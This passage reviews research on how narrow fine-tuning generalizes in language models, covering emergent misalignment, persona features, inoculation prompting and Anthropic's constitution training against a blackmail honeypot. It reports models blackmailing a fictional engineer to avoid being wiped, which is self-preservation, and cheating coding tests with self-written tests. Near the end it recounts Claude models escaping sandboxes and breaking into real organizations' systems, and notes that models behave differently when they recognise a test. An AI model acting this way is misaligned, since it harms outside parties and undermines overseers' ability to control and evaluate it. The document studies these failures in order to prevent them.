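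The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that creature words were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. The system prompt for that personality instructed the model to be a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as common with the personality as without it.

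The prompt explains some of this, since a playful mentor might well mention a goblin. To find out whether training also contributed, OpenAI took responses generated during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

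That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as goblin mentions rose in samples with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. For example, if they tripled from 3% to 9% with the prompt, they might have tripled from 0.04% to 0.12% without it.

The habit then also spread through reused data. Developers often reuse responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as SFT data. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model trained on such examples learns the habit directly, even if it is no longer rewarded.

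OpenAI does not describe training the same model without the Nerdy reward, so its evidence is correlational. The evidence is still much more specific than OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, because it identifies one reward signal and shows which words that signal favoured.

### Removing the cause and suppressing the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These measures addressed the cause, but the training changes could only help models that had not yet been trained.

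GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction against creature words to the developer prompt, which works like a system prompt, as a stopgap that took effect immediately. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who prefer the goblin mentions.

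With only the instruction, goblins could still have reached later models through training data that included GPT-5.5's responses. Removing only the reward would not have changed GPT-5.5. The data filter is also a targeted fix, because it catches only listed words. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so adding it to the list would have removed good examples too.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

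A stray mention of a goblin does little harm, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered a more serious kind of spread, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The requests did not ask for insecure code. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

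*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model in the original study gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed before the experiment. The 6% figure is the better guide to how often the fault appears, because the researchers had picked the eight questions.

Two controls help explain the result. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. The second control is more informative because the code was nearly identical but the implied intent differed. The assistant was helping someone who wanted vulnerable code, for a security class for example, instead of harming an unsuspecting programmer.

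The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers had no such effect. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which is a problem for developers who rely on people to spot bad examples.

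Reinforcement learning produced the same fault in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. A reward gives the model only one number per answer, whereas a written example also carries its author's style, so the broad misbehaviour must have been easy to reach from what the model had already learned.

Some narrow faults spread less. When Wang and colleagues trained a model in a way that led it to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

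### The persona explanation

In the leading explanation, a model learns during pretraining to write as many kinds of character, and post-training trains it to usually write as one of them, the helpful assistant. A villain is much more likely than that assistant to plant vulnerabilities in a stranger's code. Training the model on answers that do this therefore makes it more likely to write as a villain, including when it answers questions about money or politics.

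To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen after the harmful fine-tuning and added each one to the original GPT-4o's activations. They narrowed these to ten that could make the original model misaligned when added and suppress misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted. They named the strongest "toxic persona". Mentions of a similar character, such as a "bad boy persona", also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the retrained reasoning models.

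In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text associated with them. The search returned stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This suggests that the character comes from pretraining text and that the narrow fine-tuning only makes it more prominent.

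Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful training. Identical responses were run through an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of directions. The directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped by 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 expected for random directions.

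Removing these directions from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

Two of Nadaf's other results weaken the case. First, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked that learning and not just its spread. Second, the educational control failed on this model. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the same code framed as educational. Nadaf found the expected difference in the first step of training, but it was small and did not show up in the answers.

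### Evidence against a single evil character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They collected 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the harmful training data. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with a rank correlation between distance and harmfulness that averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations measured before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned each answer would be afterwards.

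If the model had simply become evil, distance should matter much less. When Li and colleagues instead used the system prompt to tell models to act evil, misalignment had no consistent relationship with distance. Format also mattered, since rewriting the training examples in another form, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the misalignment on average.

In copies of one Olmo model, the directions associated with misalignment depended on the training data. Those learned from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but those learned from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the copy trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. A developer who finds a misalignment direction in one model and removes it from another could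 therefore make the second model more misaligned.

One weakness is that open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a harmful answer, also tended to be closer to three of the four datasets. The insecure-code data did not have this problem but still showed the same pattern.

These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning produces a single bad character that appears in every conversation. They are compatible with a looser version of the persona explanation, in which fine-tuning strengthens a bad character mostly in contexts that resemble the training data, and different data strengthen different characters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the effects differ by training data: models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to give harmful recommendations. It describes the reason for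 the broad spread as unsettled.

### Goblins in a controlled experiment

If spread follows regular patterns, a developer may be able to predict it before training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default persona, which answers when there is no system prompt and influences all the other personas. If so, training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default should change behaviour everywhere, while training under one that evokes a very different persona should mostly affect that persona.

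They tested this with four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins. To create the goblin data, they instructed a Qwen model to be nerdy and always include a goblin, then gave it ordinary requests. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, it quoted the ancient wisdom of the goblins. The researchers trained two small models on each habit under each of 15 system prompts, for 120 runs in all. To measure how narrow each result was, they subtracted the habit's average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt.

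Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. Prompts that moved the activations farther tended to give narrower results, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They present distance as a way to rank prompts and don't claim that it gives the actual rate of spread.

The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" is close to the default, and when the model was trained to mention goblins under it, the mentions spread widely beyond that prompt. To limit the spread, the researchers added a penalty for any change in the model's responses when there was no system prompt. The table gives the percentage of responses that mentioned goblins.

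| Model | Training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | With penalty | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With penalty | 64.0 | 6.1 |

Earlier training also affects how far a new habit spreads. Goblin training under three other system prompts produced goblins in 63.8% of responses under the training prompt and only 0.4% elsewhere. A model that had first learned the habit with no system prompt already produced goblins in 46.4% of responses elsewhere, and the same training raised that rate to 68.0%, an increase of about 22 points compared with almost none without the earlier stage. Earlier goblin training with no system prompt also made sycophancy taught under other prompts less confined to them. The gap between the sycophancy rates under the training prompt and elsewhere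 shrank from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

This complicates OpenAI's account. Zhao and colleagues used the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt as one of their prompts, and the goblin habit trained under it mostly appeared only when that prompt was present, with a gap of 61.9 points. A nerdy prompt alone may therefore not be enough to spread the habit. The reused training data and the model's long history of earlier training probably also contributed. The comparison is loose because OpenAI used reinforcement learning on far larger models.

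*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) suggests where in the network such a habit sits. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when it writes. A small Qwen model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did, but its rate rose to 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned model's stored results. Much of the change came from a few tokens that are the same in every training example, such as the standard system prompt and the markers just before the reply. Those tokens also appear in conversations about other subjects, which could explain how the effects of narrow training spread.

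### Predicting one rate from another

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, varied the subject of the conversation and not the system prompt. They trained five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, then counted unsafe answers about that subject and others, such as do-it-yourself (DIY) repairs. They repeated this with many learning rates, dataset sizes and other settings. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to one line:

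Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. For medicine and DIY, the line accounted for 97% of the variation across all five models (R² = 0.97), even though the models came from different families and one does not use attention.

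Gentler training mostly reduced the spread to other subjects by making the model learn less in the subject it was trained on. For instance, limiting the size of the weight changes reduced unsafe DIY advice largely because the model learned less from the medical examples. This is a problem for a developer who wants the model to learn the lesson fully in one subject without changing its behavior in others.

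The slope, β, changed when the researchers trained different layers of the network. It was 0.63 for medicine and DIY when they trained only the first three layers, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. The table below illustrates this difference by applying both slopes with the same invented value of α, −0.5.

| Unsafe medical answers (%) | Unsafe DIY answers, first three layers (%) | Unsafe DIY answers, last three layers (%) |
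|---|---|---|
| 50.0 | 31 | 31 |
| 84.1 | 55 | 45 |
| 97.7 | 78 | 59 |

For the middle row, the first slope gives −0.5 + 0.63 × 1 = 0.13, which corresponds to 55%. A lower slope makes the most difference when the model has learned the habit thoroughly.

The real lines also differ in α, so Mukherjee and colleagues compared runs that had reached nearly the same rate in the training subject. Over all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the rate in other subjects by a median of only 2 points. Where both runs gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training subject, the median reduction was 28 points. Even then, the rate in other subjects often remained well above zero, so restricting the layers reduces the spread but doesn't stop it.

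The line is useful for forecasting but imprecise. When the researchers fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. For unsafe advice, 7 of 50 predictions were less accurate than using the new model's average. With a stricter grader, 4.3% of answers in a large matched sample were rated unsafe instead of 25.4%, but the slopes were similar.

Sycophancy behaved differently. Models trained to flatter users about law flattered them about finance or sport at nearly the same rate, whichever layers the researchers trained. All these tests involved users with mistaken beliefs, so they don't show whether one form of sycophancy leads to others. Earlier experiments found that sycophancy spreads less easily between forms than between subjects.

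### Inoculation prompting

The educational control in the insecure-code experiment suggests another way to limit spread, which is to change what the training examples imply. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a method for data that teach something useful and something unwanted at the same time. Suppose the developer of the medical model has thousands of well-informed conversations in which the replies always agree with the user. The developer would proceed as follows:

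1. Write several instructions that ask for the unwanted behaviour, such as "Behave as if the user's diagnosis is correct."
2. Give each instruction to the model before training and choose the one that produces the most agreement.
3. Add that instruction to every training prompt, leave the replies unchanged and fine-tune the model.
4. Remove the instruction when the model goes into use.

The method probably works because the instruction already makes the unwanted behaviour more likely. SFT penalizes a model by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the training response. If the model gives an agreeable reply a probability of 1% without the instruction, the penalty is 4.6, and training has to change the weights a lot. If the instruction raises the probability to 60%, the penalty is only 0.5. The model then has less to learn about agreeing, but it can still learn from the medical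 content.

Results on small models support this. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B entirely on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse. In four of the five cases tested, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to protect better against learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

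An inoculation prompt's effectiveness can depend heavily on its wording. In a sycophancy experiment on arithmetic, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it far less effective. Two of six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to, and protection may fade over longer training. The developer also has to know about the fault in advance, so a prompt could have asked for goblins only after somebody had noticed them.

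Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation only in supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues tried it in reinforcement learning on programming problems that a model could pass by writing its own meaningless test. Ordinary training led to this cheating in 42% to 55% of responses, depending on the system prompt. Inoculation lowered the range only to 23% to 45% and lost most of the gain in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which penalizes changes to the default persona, cut cheating to 0.2% or less and kept most of the gain. The comparison doesn't settle which method is better, because they were evaluating their own method and tried only one inoculation prompt on one small model. However, the penalty has the advantage that developers don't need to identify the fault first.

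### The same spread in a general method

General alignment methods depend on the same kind of generalization that made the goblins spread. Li, Phuong and Tan relied on it when they trained GPT-4.1 to admit errors on school-level questions, which led the model to reveal secret goals in long tasks. Anthropic worries that, through the same process, a narrow rule about recommending professional help could teach a model to protect itself first. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can spread in this way.

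Measures that keep a bad lesson from spreading can therefore keep a good one from spreading too. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, training only the later layers made the skill carry over less to other kinds of text and other languages. A developer might accept that limit when removing one verbal tic, but would not when teaching honesty.

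The experiments also suggest how to make a lesson spread. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad advice caused more misalignment when it covered four subjects than the subjects' separate effects combined would explain. Li and colleagues found that distance from the training data predicted misbehaviour, so training on examples from many subjects should leave fewer situations far from that data. If the educational control holds in large models, the reasons that examples give or imply also affect what a model learns. These findings favour the approach of the developer who trained the medical model on tax law, computer bugs and weak poems, with replies that explain why agreement would not help.

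But most of this evidence comes from teaching models to behave badly. Good behaviour may not spread as easily, since post-training has already brought the assistant close to the helpful character and there is less left to change. One attempt to make it spread involves training models on stories about well-behaved AIs.

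## Blackmail in tests of Claude, and training on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in a test, its own models and those of other companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. The finding led the company to change how it trains Claude. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a model on near-copies of the test, then on material that barely resembled it. Because they tried both on the same model, their results compare a targeted fix with general methods more directly than the earlier cases do.

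### The blackmail test

The test is a honeypot, a staged situation that gives a model both a temptation and the means to misbehave. In one version, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that the company has changed direction and that an employee called Kyle will soon wipe the model, with the chief executive's approval. It also reads that Kyle is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object to it or threaten to expose the affair.

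Models that chose the threat often acknowledged what was wrong with it. One wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", then reasoned that a shutdown would permanently end its ability to pursue its goal. Of two companion honeypots, one tested whether models would sabotage research and the other whether they would frame someone for a crime.

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models behind them. Both finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test, so their pretraining data could not have included reports of it.

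### A gap in safety training

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail:

- Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded it.
- It was a side effect of other training, such as practice at difficult tasks.
- Safety training had left a gap, and the model filled it with what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers think a gap in Claude 4's safety training is largely responsible for the blackmail. Almost all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools, so it had seen very few examples of how an assistant should act when working alone with an email account. The scenario also resembles the opening of a thriller about an AI, and in the web text the model was trained on, the AIs in such stories often turn on the people who run them.

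In a sabotage test set in cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. Some of the good behaviour evidently depended on the model taking itself to be Claude. The rate of misbehaviour was still quite high under the name Claude, so the safety training had not solved the problem even in that case.

The rest of the evidence comes from what reduced the blackmail. Training a base model on better text helped, even when its later training stayed the same. Misbehaviour also fell during further reinforcement learning on safety tasks, including in a model that had received no special preparation. The rate should have risen if that reinforcement learning had been rewarding blackmail.

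This makes the first explanation unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against the second, because that experiment's reinforcement learning used only harmlessness tasks. A remedy can also work without addressing the original cause, so training on well-chosen text might reduce blackmail even if training on coding tasks had produced it. Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiments provide some independent support, since removing most discussion of AI from the training text made their models choose misaligned actions less often. Researchers would have to train the same model with and without the tasks meant to improve its abilities to rule out the second explanation.

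### Training on near-copies of the test

The team first tried a targeted fix. It had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. The team then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the resulting transcripts, after a second model had removed those in which the assistant used the unethical method.

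This lowered the average misbehaviour rate on the three honeypots only from 22% to 15%, although every training example showed an assistant making the right choice in a very similar situation. Choosing the transcripts by the scores of Anthropic's preference model, which supplies rewards in RLHF, was even less effective. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model was no better than Claude at judging how an assistant should act in such a setting.

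The researchers then added an instruction to the system prompt while generating the answers, and deleted that instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to admit uncertainty, act openly within the rules, argue against rules the model found unjust and leave the final decision to people. The researchers again removed every transcript in which the assistant misbehaved. Training on the rest reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

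Two transcripts show how the answers differed. In one written without the instruction, an AI that assesses damaged boat propellers declines to sabotage a competitor. It mentions its integrity but spends most of its answer on the competitor's safety record. In one written with the instruction, an AI is unfairly compared with another system and could win by altering the performance data. It explains that this would be falsification, says the comparison is flawed, and decides to raise the problem through proper channels.

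Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. The experiment supports this, but it didn't vary the reasons alone. The instruction also encouraged the assistant to defer to people and object openly, so the better transcripts may have shown better conduct as well as better explanations. A cleaner test would delete the explanations from the better transcripts and train a second copy of the model on the rest.

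Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that fits the bad answers used in training. The researchers also tried the opposite, training the model on well-behaved answers with an instruction in the prompt to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misbehaviour further. The instruction made the good answers less likely, so the model had more to learn from them. For example, if the model hypothetically gave a good answer a probability of 80% without the instruction and 30% with it, the training penalty would rise from 0.2 to 1.2.

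### Advice for people facing a dilemma

In the best dataset, a user described a difficult situation in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. The scenarios involved no tools and no AI in danger. In one example, the head of cybersecurity for a regional power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to disrupt the network without human approval. The existing limit is 10% of capacity, but attacks now move faster than staff can approve a response.

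The assistant declines to choose a number, explaining that the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only the defences that are easy to reverse. For the medical model that agreed with users' mistakes, an equivalent example might involve a nurse asking whether to go along with a patient's belief that antibiotics cure flu. The nurse is tempted to flatter the patient, and the model explains why that would be wrong.

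The table compares this dataset with the near-copies of the test. The percentages are averages over the three honeypots.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Near-copies of the test | about 30 | 15 |
| Near-copies, answers written with the best instruction | about 30 | about 3 |
| The same method with more data | about 85 | about 1 |
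| Advice to users | 3 | about 1 |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which tests for many kinds of misbehaviour. This result matters more, because a developer can't train on every situation that its model will meet.

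Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company trained on honeypot-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike those scenarios it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the later 4.6 models, which had no such training. These models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is less informative than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

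Even Sonnet 4.5's score of almost zero is doubtful. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how the model seemed perfectly aligned on Anthropic's tests because it realized when it was being tested. Training on thousands of imitation tests could plausibly make a model better at spotting real ones, while training on advice about a power grid seems less likely to do so.

### What the constitution added to the answers

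Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice dataset itself, although it was also the model with the fault. The process had five main steps:

1. Give the model a summary of the fault and Anthropic's constitution, then ask for relevant principles and for situations that would test them.
2. Draft a user's request for each situation.
3. Review the request and rewrite it to sound more like a real person.
4. Generate an answer, with instructions to follow the constitution.
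5. Show the conversation and the relevant part of the constitution to a fresh copy of the model, which rewrites the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

When the researchers repeated the experiment without the third step, misbehaviour rose to 2%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Without the last step, it rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Training on advice about dilemmas therefore helped little unless the answers were very good, and a general method can fail as badly as a targeted one if its examples are mediocre.

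Sonnet 4 could already write the better answers when it had the constitution in its context. Training made it apply the same principles without the text, and to its own actions as well as a user's. Similarly, when researchers recovered censored facts from Qwen, the model already had most of what they wanted from it.

The method is less general than it looks because, in the first step, the model that wrote the data had a description of the fault (an AI willing to take extreme action to advance its interests) and chose principles to address it. The advice differs from the honeypots in form and setting, but it teaches a closely related lesson about not bypassing oversight. These results can't show whether the same examples would reduce a less related fault, such as making up birthdays.

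### Teaching the constitution through documents

If good explanations helped, a fuller account of Claude's principles might help more. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a base model on machine-written text that resembles ordinary pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the model on a small, general set of conversations so that it could act as an assistant. They trained a comparison model on the same conversations but without the documents.

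To produce the documents, Claude first listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided each into narrower ones, such as a French podcast known for doubting progress in AI. It then drafted the documents, and fresh copies of Claude revised them and removed any that conflicted with the constitution. Claude was told to include some critical and neutral documents, since real writing about the constitution would not all be favourable. The most effective texts imitated web pages or discussed the constitution as a student might discuss a country's.

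The researchers also turned the documents into conversations in which a user asked about the assistant's values and the assistant gave the same information. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and invented less about it than those trained on the conversations. Results for the two formats were closer on open questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, whereas a model trained to state unfamiliar facts in conversation may learn to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues' work on hallucination also suggests this risk.

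Across many versions, models that remembered more of the constitution also did better on open questions and on the blackmail test. This makes it unlikely that they had only memorized the constitution without acting on it. However, the versions with better recall had often trained on more text, which could have helped in other ways.

A mixture of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. A mixture with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling when the amount of text reached 350 million tokens.

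A model that blackmails someone in 19% of tests is still not safe to use. This figure can't be compared with the 1% for advice, because the two experiments started from different models. The advice experiment trained Sonnet 4, which already had full post-training. The document experiment trained a base model, which then had only light training as an assistant. The 19% also covers only the blackmail test, while the 1% is an average over three honeypots.

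### Stories about well-behaved AIs

A story can show what a character does and what it thinks and feels while deciding. In the first experiment with stories, a base model wrote fiction about a superintelligent AI that followed the constitution. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories lowered misbehaviour on the honeypots, although the stories were not written to address blackmail or similar temptations.

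The later stories, about 12,000 in all, were designed more deliberately. Many showed an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult but ordinary conversation, and included its inner monologue. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The idea depends on the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, except that the model is meant to take on a sound character instead of a villain's.

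Kutasov and colleagues believe that the characters' psychological health matters, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work equally well. To find out, they would need to compare the stories with versions that keep the plot but remove the inner monologue. Until someone does that, the stories are better evidence for training on examples of good character than for training on reasons.

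The models also didn't fully adopt the new character. They gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. The researchers still found this gap after adding conversations with high-quality answers, and found it even in Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what Claude is like without consistently applying that description to itself.

### Effects during and after reinforcement learning

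Further training often weakens a correction, so the team tested whether the effect of the documents would last. It prepared four versions of a small Claude model, one of which had only general fine-tuning. The other three were trained on the constitution documents, and then one on general examples, one on examples of harmless behaviour and one on examples of questions about the model's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning.

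The models trained on documents kept their advantage, and the reinforcement learning improved them further. This is encouraging, but it is a mild test of durability, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. A harder test, by He and colleagues, retrained a repaired model on its original fault. A comparable test for Claude would use tasks that reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages it.

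The last experiment changed the reinforcement learning. Anthropic's existing safety tasks covered many subjects, but most contained only a harmful request, sometimes with a short system prompt. The researchers kept the requests and added longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances that seemed to justify helping. They also added descriptions of tools, though the model never needed to use them.

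With these changes, honeypot scores improved faster during training. The effect was small but statistically significant, even though the additions had little in common with blackmail. The model had apparently linked its safety training partly to the format of a simple chat, and even irrelevant tools weakened that link. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also found that variety mattered. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents develop fixes, and those developed against only one benchmark did not generalize.

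According to Kutasov and colleagues, the benefits of advice, documents and varied tasks add up. This helps developers, but it makes it harder to tell how much each contributed to the improvement in released models.

### Evidence from open models

Anthropic trained the models and wrote the constitution, the training data and the tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers might get different results, because details of Anthropic's methods may matter in ways they haven't documented. Experiments on open models are therefore especially valuable, since anyone can repeat them.

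Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce a related method from OpenAI. In the original study, Jagadeesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic scenarios, and reported improvements on several alignment tests. OpenAI did not publish its scenarios or training data, so Samyani and Jozdien wrote their own. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step, or 51,200 responses in total.

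The main results held up. The trained model showed the traits more strongly in subjects its training hadn't covered, did better on separate alignment tests, and was harder to corrupt with a prompt that gave it a bad persona. But the gains were much smaller when the researchers trained two newer open models from other families.

Samyani and Jozdien suggest that the newer models had less room to improve, or needed better examples than the ones they had written. The second explanation fits Anthropic's finding that a single rewriting step accounted for the difference between 19% and 1%. It would also make the method less useful to other developers, who may need a very good model to write the examples before they can improve their own.

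This experiment supports the claim that the effects of training in good character can spread, at least in one model. It can't confirm that explanations cause the spread, because it rewarded traits and didn't compare answers with and without reasons.

### Claude's intrusions into real systems

Kutasov and colleagues warned in May 2026 that their tests might miss situations in which Claude would do serious harm. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The company later found a fourth incident, from January.

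In each case, the model was taking part in an exercise that required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret text. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's later assessment, from September, describes what four models did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
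- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records.
- An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts, then stopped when it realized that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had tried to abandon the task and found no way to do so.

By May, Anthropic had used the methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe on every production model since Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 therefore probably received this training, and Mythos 5 very likely did too. The early version of Opus 4.6 may have received only part of it.

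Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. The company changed its view after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record. Stronger clues that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. Only unambiguous proof made it stop. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the task, were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

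This is a serious problem for training on reasons. Mythos 5 gave the reason that nobody real would be hurt, but weakening that reason barely changed its actions. A model can learn excellent principles about harm and still do harm if it interprets the facts to suit its task. The advice dataset teaches a model to weigh dilemmas that users have described honestly, but gives it little practice at noticing bias in its own reading of the evidence.

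The conditions were unusual because the models had instructions to hack something and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests. The company found no sign that the models were trying to preserve themselves or pursue goals beyond the exercise, so the intrusions don't show that the correction for blackmail failed. However, the mistaken instructions can't explain all of the unauthorized behavior. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions online during a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

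Anthropic then built simulations of similar situations. In one, the model could complete the exercise only by going outside its permitted scope. In another, it had an ordinary programming task that it couldn't finish without probing or escaping its sandbox, the closed environment it was working in. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action or tried to escape.

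| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

All eight models came after Opus 4.5, yet their rates of severe harm range from 12% to 82%, so training on the constitution evidently isn't the only thing that determines the outcome. The rates probably overstate what would happen in normal use, because the model running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, they had also correctly stated that the environment was simulated.

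Recognizing a test can therefore raise or lower a model's score. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it noticed it was being tested, while these later models took more risks when they thought the scenario wasn't real.

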